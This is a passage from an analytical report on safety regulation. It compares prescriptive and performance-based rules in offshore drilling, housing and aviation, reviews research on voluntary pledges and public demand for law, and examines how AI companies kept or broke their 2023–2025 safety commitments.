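The government also issued prescriptive rules. One in October 2010 required the pressure test that the crew had misread. The well control rule of 2016 tightened requirements for blowout preventers, monitoring from shore and the pressure of drilling fluid. In 2019 the Trump administration left most of the 2016 rule in place but gave companies more freedom over monitoring and testing. It also dropped a plan for the government to approve the organisations that verify equipment. The Biden administration restored some of the stricter requirements in 2023.

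Britain and the United States both now combine detailed rules with management systems. However, a British operator must persuade the regulator that its whole installation is safe before it starts operating. An American company needs permits for its wells and must have a safety management system, but the regulator does not have to approve that system in advance.

The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon, which reported in January 2011, favoured moving closer to the North Sea approach. It found that from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. This is stronger evidence for the British system than the leak figures are. But the comparison covers only six years, and the two regions also differed in weather, equipment and workforces, so it can't show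 how much of the gap came from the rules.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced varied local by-laws with a performance-based national code. Roofs and outside walls, for example, had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage. Builders could follow officially approved methods or persuade an inspector that another method would work as well. The inspector could come from the local council or from a private firm that competed for the builder's business.

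In the 1990s, builders put up thousands of houses in a fashionable Mediterranean style, with flat plaster-like walls and little or no roof overhang. Many had no drained gap behind the outer surface, so water that entered through small cracks stayed trapped against the wooden frame. Many frames rotted because builders had begun to use untreated pine.

A wall like this can look fine when the inspector approves it and take years to rot. By then, the developer's company may no longer exist. The political scientist Peter May, in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), blamed weak accountability. The law had given builders and inspectors more discretion without adequate ways to hold them accountable for the results.

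In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that the problem affected about 42,000 homes, with a plausible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and would cost NZ$11.3 billion in total, or about NZ$270,000 per home. The flexible code was only part of the cause. The country's official standards had also come to accept untreated timber, so a builder could follow an approved method and still produce a house that rotted.

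A new Building Act in 2004 kept the performance-based code, but the government began to license builders and required councils to meet set standards as inspectors. Officials also made the approved methods more detailed, specifying treated timber for vulnerable frames and a drained gap behind riskier kinds of wall. Lost trust made the rules more detailed in this case, and the added detail probably made houses better.

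### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. It has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, because it has too few staff and the manufacturers know their designs best. Under the system that covered the 737 MAX, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, so they had to represent the regulator while working for a company that wanted its aircraft approved quickly. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later published, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

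The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved that part by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

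Under American certification rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Boeing put an MCAS malfunction in a less serious category because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The standard was strict, but it depended on this assumption, which neither Boeing nor the FAA had tested properly.

The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, and they agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

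A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. Poor maintenance and the crews' responses contributed to the first crash, but a false sensor reading triggered MCAS in both.

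Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and the law penalises managers who interfere with these employees' work. Before delegating decisions about a critical system, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. The law also requires large manufacturers to have safety management systems, though the FAA did not finalise the necessary rule until 2024.

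Most of these requirements concern disclosure and oversight, and Congress kept delegation. One was prescriptive. From the end of 2022, the FAA could not certify a new airliner unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval then, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

### When flexible rules work

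A flexible rule needs a regulator that can tell good evidence from bad. HSE's engineers questioned the operators' calculations and got equipment replaced. New Zealand's inspectors often couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar wall would last, and the FAA relied on a safety assessment whose assumptions it had not checked. A regulator also has to act on what it learns, which the FAA failed to do after its own analysis in December 2018.

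Flexible rules work only if regulators can measure the results early enough to prevent harm. They can count leaks on oil platforms and respond before a platform explodes. Rot inside a wall may go unseen for years, and a design flaw in an airliner may show up only when it crashes. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese argues that the case for flexible rules rests largely on theory, with little research on how well they work in practice.

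Coglianese also warns that a company can score well on a measurement while defeating its purpose, much as a school can teach to the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them. On American roads, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The fraud began to emerge when independent researchers tested the cars in ordinary driving.

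Flexible rules therefore also need to make it hard for companies to hide failure. British operators must report dangerous leaks, and the 2015 regulations require them to tell workers how to raise concerns confidentially. Before Piper Alpha, workers who complained about safety risked being labelled "not required back", according to The Independent.

If a regulator lacks the expertise or information to judge a company's argument, a detailed rule may be safer because it is easier to check. A building inspector can see whether a wall has a drained gap without predicting how the wall will age. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and doesn't activate if they disagree significantly. If a rule had required that from the start, the FAA could have enforced it without judging how quickly pilots would react.

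## What research found about distrust and the demand for rules, 1998 to 2023

Industrial history shows which laws followed which scandals, but it can rarely show whether lost trust led to the laws. Economists and political scientists have studied that link more directly, with models, surveys and experiments. Their work also helps explain why companies make voluntary promises, and those reasons affect what happens when companies break their promises.

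### Promises as a way to avoid law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli in 1998, and John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett in 2000, analysed voluntary environmental measures as a response to the threat of regulation. Lyon explained the argument in a 2003 article for the Cato Institute. Politics is burdensome for everyone who takes part and often produces inflexible rules. If an industry deals with the most urgent part of a problem itself, the public may decide that the rest isn't worth a political fight. The industry then avoids regulation and can still choose its own methods.

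Suppose that a rule would cost a company 100 and has a 30 per cent chance of passing. The expected cost is 30, so a pledge that removes the threat is worth making if it costs less than 30 to keep. If the pledge only reduces the chance to 10 per cent, it is worth at most 20. In general, a company gains from making and keeping a pledge when

*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

where *c* is the cost of keeping the pledge, *L* is the cost of the law, and *p* and *q* are the chances of the law passing without the pledge and with it.

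Now suppose the pledge costs 20 to keep and removes the threat while people believe it. If nobody can tell whether the company keeps its word, its cheapest option is to make the pledge and ignore it. But if a discovered breach raises the chance of the law to 60 per cent, breaking the pledge has an expected cost of 60 × *d*, where *d* is the chance of discovery. The company will then keep its pledge if *d* is above one in three. If discovery only returned the chance of the law to 30 per cent, *d* would have to be above two in three. The prospect of a backlash therefore also gives companies a reason to keep their pledges.

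In this example, a company that calculates correctly never makes the law more likely by breaking its pledge. It breaks the pledge only if *d* is below one in three, and the chance of the law is then below 20 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the company had made no pledge.

This result can change if competition makes the pledge more expensive to keep. If the cost rises from 20 to 80, the company will break its promise even when discovery is certain, and the chance of the law rises to 60 per cent. The result can also change when several companies share a reputation. Suppose ten companies break the same pledge, each with a one-in-four chance of discovery, and a single discovered breach raises the chance of the law to 60 per cent for all of them. The chance that at least one is caught is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, so the law has about a 57 per cent chance of passing. No single company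 has much reason to keep the pledge, because at least one of the others will probably be caught anyway. Both conditions are plausible for AI, where a few well-known companies compete intensely and the cost of a safety measure can be hard to predict.

Lyon and his co-authors thought industry pledges were unlikely to harm the public. If a pledge proved inadequate, citizens could still press for a law, and they would have saved their political resources until then. But this assumes citizens discover the pledge is inadequate in time to prevent serious harm.

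### How pledges affect the demand for law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people lose interest in a law when companies voluntarily regulate themselves. Their samples were 1,708 American adults, 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society (a bird conservation group), 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition, and two groups of government officials, with 923 and 608 members (*Supporting Information*, 2018).

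The researchers first asked people whether the government should adopt a strict environmental rule, such as a ban on neonics, a type of insecticide that may kill bees. They then asked people to suppose that the manufacturers had taken voluntary steps. In the shallow version, manufacturers offered farmers free training in safe use. In the deep version, they also stopped selling neonics to farmers whose crops attract bees. The researchers varied whether all manufacturers took part or only half. Other questions covered tuna fishing, car fuel efficiency, genetically modified food, plastic packaging and wind turbines.

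The table shows how far support for the government's rule fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person in these groups considered three issues, and the ranges cover the average results for the first, second and third. A negative number means support rose.

| Group | All companies, deep pledge | All companies, shallow pledge | Half of companies, either pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon supporters | 20 to 21 | 13 to 16 | 1 to 3 |
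| Petition signers | 17 to 19 | 10 to 13 | −1 to 1 |
| Officials, first group | 11 to 12 | 7 to 10 | −1 to 2 |

The public also became less supportive of regulation, especially when every company took part. But people did not distinguish between demanding and modest pledges, so a company that only wants to calm the public may have little reason to promise more than the minimum.

With the second group of officials, the researchers varied the share of companies that joined. Support for regulation fell by 1 to 4 points when about half took part, 4 to 6 points at 75 per cent, 8 at 95 per cent, and 13 or 14 when every company joined. A few holdouts can therefore remove much of the protection from regulation that the other companies gain by pledging.

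In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. In the published article, they wrote that the effects were strongest when all companies joined. This weaker claim fits the data better. In an analysis limited to each Audubon supporter's first issue and first scenario, pledges by half the industry still reduced support by 6 to 8 points, compared with 17 to 19 for pledges by the whole industry.

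Participants read hypothetical scenarios and had to assume that companies would keep their pledges, so the experiments can't show what happens after a breach. Only 9 per cent of the officials invited to the first survey and 6 per cent of those invited to the second responded in full, and most of them worked in local government. Most of the proposed rules were bans, and people who think a pledge makes a ban unnecessary might still want a law that requires companies to publish information.

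### Pledges that encourage law

Some research points the other way. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), calls the findings contradictory and cites a study in which commitments by individual companies moderately increased support for regulation. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also set out to test whether corporate action makes people more likely to support a law, or less likely because they think companies have the problem under control.

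These findings may not conflict. An industry-wide pledge suggests that the problem is solved. When one company acts alone, the problem remains, but people learn that a solution is affordable.

Lyon describes a case of this kind involving DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol called for a 50 per cent cut in CFC production by 1999. After new evidence of the damage emerged in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In June 1990 governments tightened the protocol to phase them out by 2000, and many people credited DuPont's promise with making this possible. DuPont also gained the most from the change because it was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes. Kept promises can also lead to strict law, and the company that made the promise may want that result.

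### When people hear that a pledge is hollow

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) came closer to testing a broken promise. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults took part in an experiment about either plastic packaging in shops or carbon emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about a parliamentary procedure. Another read about the industry's voluntary measures. A third read about the same measures and then an accusation, laid out like a magazine article, that the companies were exaggerating them to protect their profits. The article on packaging argued that paper was no better for the environment than plastic, and that companies' green claims were often "a bold lie".

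The accusation reduced people's confidence in the companies. Those who read it rated the effectiveness of the voluntary measures 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who read the neutral text, and were more likely to think that protecting the environment was against the companies' interests.

But the accusation barely changed demand for regulation. Support for making companies report publicly on their progress was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only about the voluntary measures, and this difference was only weakly significant. Support for a law to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars did not change significantly. Neither kind of support differed significantly from that of people who had read the neutral text.

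One possible reason is that many people already wanted stricter rules on plastic, which left less room for support to grow. The people who did move towards regulation were mostly on the political right or less concerned about the environment, and they had supported it less to begin with. Another possible reason is that people who read the accusation about packaging also put more responsibility on consumers, so some may have decided to change what they bought rather than ask for a law. Opinion might shift more on a newer subject like AI, where fewer people have settled views, but we can't tell from this experiment.

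An accusation of exaggeration is also milder than proof that a company broke a specific promise. One text in a survey can't reproduce months of news coverage, or a campaign by an organisation that uses the breach to lobby legislators. Kolcava thinks organised pressure of this kind is a better check on companies than broad shifts in public opinion.

The result weakens the claim because it shows that people can lose faith in companies' promises without asking for a new law. Kolcava did find a small change, but it was towards a reporting requirement rather than stricter control of what companies sell.

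### Distrustful countries and their rules

Over longer periods, distrust and regulation do go together. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) compared up to 57 countries, using surveys in which people said whether most others could be trusted or "you need to be very careful". They measured regulation mainly by the number of steps needed to open a business. Differences in distrust account for about a third of the variation between countries in this measure.

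The relationship remains after adjusting for income, education and population. By the paper's estimates, a country where 80 per cent of people distrust others would require about 77 per cent more steps than a similar country where 40 per cent do. Distrust of large companies and of civil servants is also associated with heavier regulation. But the pattern does not hold when poor countries are considered separately.

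The economists explain the link with a model in which some people are honest and others are not. Anyone can try to start a business. Only dishonest owners harm everyone else, for example through pollution or dangerous products. Voters decide whether to let anyone open a business or to require an official's permission. The officials come from the same population as the owners. Honest officials can't tell which applicants are honest, so they refuse them all, while dishonest officials demand a bribe.

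Let *a* be the share of people who are honest and *e* the harm from each dishonest owner. Leaving out a very small bonus that honest owners earn, the net value of business to society is

- 1/2 − (1 − *a*) × *e* without regulation
- (1 − *a*)² × (3/4 − *e*) / 2 with regulation.

If *e* is 2 and 90 per cent of people are honest, society gains 0.3 without regulation and almost nothing with it, so voters choose not to regulate. If only half are honest, society loses 0.5 without regulation and about 0.16 with it, so voters choose regulation. They switch to regulation when fewer than about 73 per cent of people are honest.

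The same formulas explain why people would want rules from a government they distrust. Voters know that the officials are corrupt, but they expect unregulated businesses to be worse. If nobody is honest, every official takes bribes, but only the more productive half of applicants can afford to pay. Corrupt regulation therefore still keeps out half of the harmful businesses, and the loss falls from 1.5 to about 0.63.

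Surveys of individuals broadly fit the model. Within the same country, people who had no confidence in major companies were more likely to say competition was harmful. They were also more likely to say the government should take more responsibility for people's welfare, but that difference was only about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to say a planned economy could be preferable to a market one.

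None of this proves that distrust causes regulation. Aghion and colleagues call their evidence consistent with that conclusion, and they say a cleaner test is difficult because almost anything in a country's history that affects trust could also affect its laws directly. They also think that distrust and regulation influence each other. After communist governments gave up most of their control over the economy around 1990, corruption and distrust of civil servants grew, and people became more hostile to competition than people in richer market economies did. In the model, heavy regulation can also make distrust last, because dishonest people do well in a system that depends on bribes.

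The study supports the idea that distrustful people want more government control, but it gives much less support to the idea that a broken AI safety pledge would make people want more control. The trust it measures is a broad attitude to other people and institutions, which parents in the model pass on to their children. A missed deadline in a company's safety framework is unlikely to change that attitude much. The model also can't show whether distrust makes people prefer prescriptive rules to flexible ones, because its officials can only allow or forbid a business.

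### How a tragedy becomes a law

Legislators still have to turn public demand into law. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin used the American drug law of 1938 to examine how a disaster can lead to legislation. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and no federal law required it to.

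A bill to strengthen drug regulation had been before Congress since 1933 without passing. After the deaths, Congress passed a version that also required evidence of safety before sale, to address the gap the deaths had exposed. Much the same happened in 1962, when the thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass Senator Kefauver's stalled bill. In both cases a bill already existed, and the disaster had identifiable victims and an obvious cause.

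A broken safety pledge usually has no victims. Legislators who already have a bill can still cite it in support, but it is unlikely to create the same urgency as a case with victims unless an accident follows.

### Pledges may delay law more than breaches hasten it

If pledges reduce the demand for law and breaches only restore it, voluntary commitments would on balance delay law. Some evidence supports this possibility, which is almost the reverse of the claim. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, shallow pledges by a whole industry reduced support for regulation by 7 to 16 points out of 100 among activists and officials. Kolcava's largest overall effect, converted to the same scale, was an increase of less than 3 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in their questions and countries. However, Kolcava also found that reading about voluntary measures did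 not significantly reduce support for regulation.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. The company regulates itself to keep the government from stepping in, and the activists boycott it partly to make the government more likely to act. In the published version, they conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

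Lyon sees a similar danger in government-sponsored voluntary programmes, which often appear after a stronger measure has failed. In 1993, for example, President Clinton's administration gave up its plan for an energy tax after fierce opposition and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes. Companies have more reason to spend money on defeating a law if they expect a voluntary programme to replace it. Online privacy in the United States looks like another case of delay, since the industry's promises helped to put off a general law.

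Voluntary pledges could still lead to bad law, even if every company keeps them, by delaying work on legislation. The laws of 1938 and 1962 both drew on bills that legislators had debated for years before the disaster. If pledges persuade legislators that they don't need to prepare a bill, and a serious accident then happens, the legislators will have to write one in a hurry.

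## AI companies' first safety pledges and the first breaches, 2023 to 2025

The first major AI pledges came with a plan for legislation, although voluntary pledges can delay it. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The Biden administration wanted binding rules before any company had broken a promise, so a later law isn't in itself evidence of a backlash.

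### What the companies promised

The most concrete White House commitments concerned new models. Companies promised red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous. Testers from inside and outside the company would check whether a model could copy itself or help people break into computers or build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Companies would limit access to unreleased model weights to employees who needed it, and set up programmes to detect insider threats. They would also publish a report, with safety test results, on each significant new public release.

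Other commitments were much vaguer. For example, companies promised to prioritise research on AI's risks to society, and to develop AI that would help with problems like cancer and climate change, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company could therefore release a model slightly weaker than the best one on the market without having to report on it.

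In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all seven of the first White House signatories, Elon Musk's xAI, and developers from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. The text, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below those thresholds.

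This was a strong promise, but each company chose its own thresholds. One company could keep its word by holding back any model that helps a biology student make a dangerous virus, and another by holding back only models that can guide someone with no training. Companies could also change their approach later, as long as they published the changes and their reasons. Changing a Seoul framework without saying so is therefore a breach, even if the new version is reasonable.

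Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators, covering secure storage, limited access and a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

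The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent, or four indicators. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
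| Publish reports on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights were the weakest area on either of the paper's two averages, which differ because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 per cent, but the detailed scores give it full marks, which raises the average to 23 per cent.

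A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a company could score zero without having broken it. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. Companies can also have good reason to keep security measures private, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its employees would help a dishonest employee. Some signatories had little to protect because they mostly used other companies' models. Wang and colleagues also scored each company's main model whether or not it was powerful enough for the commitments to cover it.

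The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies could raise their scores just by publishing more.

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against legally required emissions reports. Nobody had comparable data on AI companies, so the 53 per cent is better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how well they behaved. It also can't show whether the pledges changed their behaviour, because there are no scores from before July 2023.

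### Pledges that companies kept

Companies kept several promises that outsiders could easily check. Before a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

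Most of the largest developers also met the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Some other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, missed the deadline.

The frameworks varied in quality, and publishing one is much easier than delaying a profitable model because of it. Still, the Seoul commitments probably led some companies to write down limits they would otherwise have left vague. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had about nine months to produce a framework and finished at the last moment, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

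### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute means the use of the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to 20 per cent and executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more. A New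 Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

The wording makes the shortfall hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023, so that it owed the team 200 by July 2027. At an even pace, the team would have received about 42 units in its ten months, or 4 per cent of the total. The team could therefore have been on schedule without ever coming close to 20 per cent. But the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 per cent is well below that pace, if it is based on the same total. OpenAI might also have planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, but it probably would not have dissolved the team so early if it had.

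On 22 July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its promise to provide compute for safety research and, if not, what share of its compute went to that research. Their letter, published by the US Senate (2024), also asked for documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its White House commitments. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its promise, and that it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not say how much compute it had provided.

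OpenAI had a point about the team, because it said in the original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for controlling future superintelligent systems, and described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate. In its reply, OpenAI counted AI safety in general. This makes the promise much easier to keep, and it counts as a silent change because OpenAI presented the broader meaning as the original one. OpenAI very probably broke the promise as its own researchers understood it, but whether it has broken the literal wording won't be clear until July 2027.

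The public might easily never have heard about this, because OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares in the company if they criticised it. Kahn's sources would therefore speak only anonymously. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced that term and would remove it.

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, praised the senators' letter. Its director said Americans had been relying on voluntary commitments "which have not always been honored" because Congress had passed no suitable law. The senators did not threaten a law in their letter, and OpenAI faced no penalty.

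### Early access for Britain's safety institute

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

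The Bletchley summit did little to clarify what AI companies had promised. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. A week later, ministers told Parliament that companies had committed to allow such tests by Britain's new AI Safety Institute. But in the written outcome, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the companies only recognise the importance of working with governments on testing, and none specifically promises to hand over a model.

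In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not jump through different hoops in every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Neither denied that there had been an agreement. The responsible department said the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

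Members of Parliament took the matter more seriously. In May 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about the reports in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), saying that a lack of access would undermine the institute's work. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, according to Computer Weekly. It also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*.

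If the companies made the promise that ministers described, some of them broke it for at least several months. But since nobody published the terms, we can't tell whether the companies broke a firm commitment or the government oversold a vague one. Access later improved. Anthropic gave the institute a new model to test before releasing it in June 2024, and later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

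The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties. The proposed duty closely matched the original promise, and none of the other early cases came as close to producing a law. By the end of 2025, however, the government had not introduced a bill.

### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental, and within days anyone could use it for free. In its White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a report on every significant new public release they covered, and to include the safety tests it had carried out. In Seoul it had also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments. But it published no safety report with the model.

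Google said that it publishes these reports when a model becomes generally available, and that it releases experimental versions earlier to gather feedback. It published a six-page report on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that the report contained little about dangerous abilities, and Google published a longer version at the end of the month.

Google missed a commitment, though only briefly, and there is no evidence that the delay hurt anyone. It could argue that it kept both promises because neither set a deadline, but that defence is weak. The White House commitment covers public releases, with no exception for experimental ones, and a report that arrives three weeks late can't help anyone decide whether to trust the model in the meantime. Google could also hardly claim that the model fell outside the commitments, since it was among the most powerful in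 the world when it came out.

In February 2025, OpenAI similarly published the safety report for its research agent, deep research, about three weeks after releasing the agent. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That explanation is more convincing than Google's, because the White House commitments covered only models that advanced the frontier.

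PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In late August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outside organisations that had tested it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

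The signatories were unhappy with a vague promise and asked for a more precise one. The chemical industry's critics got the same response after 2000, when the industry's trade association tightened Responsible Care and Congress did nothing. A precise promise of this kind would also be a useful draft for a disclosure rule.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI came to the French summit with an eight-page draft. It covered only future models that the company was not yet developing, so it placed no limits on the ones xAI was selling. xAI promised to publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May 2025.

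xAI missed the deadline without publishing a new framework or publicly explaining why. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed this out a few days later. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most powerful model so far, without a finished framework or a safety report. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for this. xAI published both documents on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline and six months after the one it had accepted in Seoul.

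This is the clearest breach of the five, because xAI missed a deadline it had set for a specific document. It also seems to have drawn the weakest official response. No government is known to have publicly objected to the delay. In July, when the framework was two months overdue, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

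### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could now relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

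There is a reasonable argument for this clause. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to make a biological weapon, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a model with the same ability, and careful companies may lose customers to careless ones. But if five companies have such a clause, one reckless release could weaken all five frameworks. People would then have several dangerous models to choose from, some of which might be cheaper or easier to misuse than the first. OpenAI would also judge whether its own conditions were met, while having a strong commercial reason to decide that they were.

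OpenAI weakened its pledge openly, and the Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks if they explain why, so adding the clause was probably not a breach. Using the clause to release a model whose risks exceeded OpenAI's original thresholds could be a breach, because the release would be hard to reconcile with the promise not to deploy such a model at all. OpenAI had not announced any use of the clause by the end of 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) already contained a similar provision.

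The same revision also narrowed OpenAI's commitment to test versions of its models that it had trained further to bring out dangerous abilities. Such tests matter because a thief who copies a model's weights can do the same training. The new version required them only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes, which he said broke the Seoul promise to explain revisions publicly. The change drew much less attention than the clause about rivals, and neither is known to have led to any official action.

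### Letters but no penalties

No company was fined, banned or otherwise sanctioned for these breaches before late 2025. The commitments carried no penalties, and neither the White House nor the governments behind the Seoul commitments set up a body to check whether companies were keeping them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might have treated a false safety promise as deception, as it had treated some false privacy promises in the 1990s, but it brought no such case over these pledges.

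Former employees, journalists and campaign groups found most of the breaches. Politicians then wrote letters and a committee report, mostly asking for information. This response fits poorly with the claim that broken pledges provoke rigid regulation, at least in these first two years. We would expect such a response from the research on policy tragedies, since these breaches had no identifiable victims.

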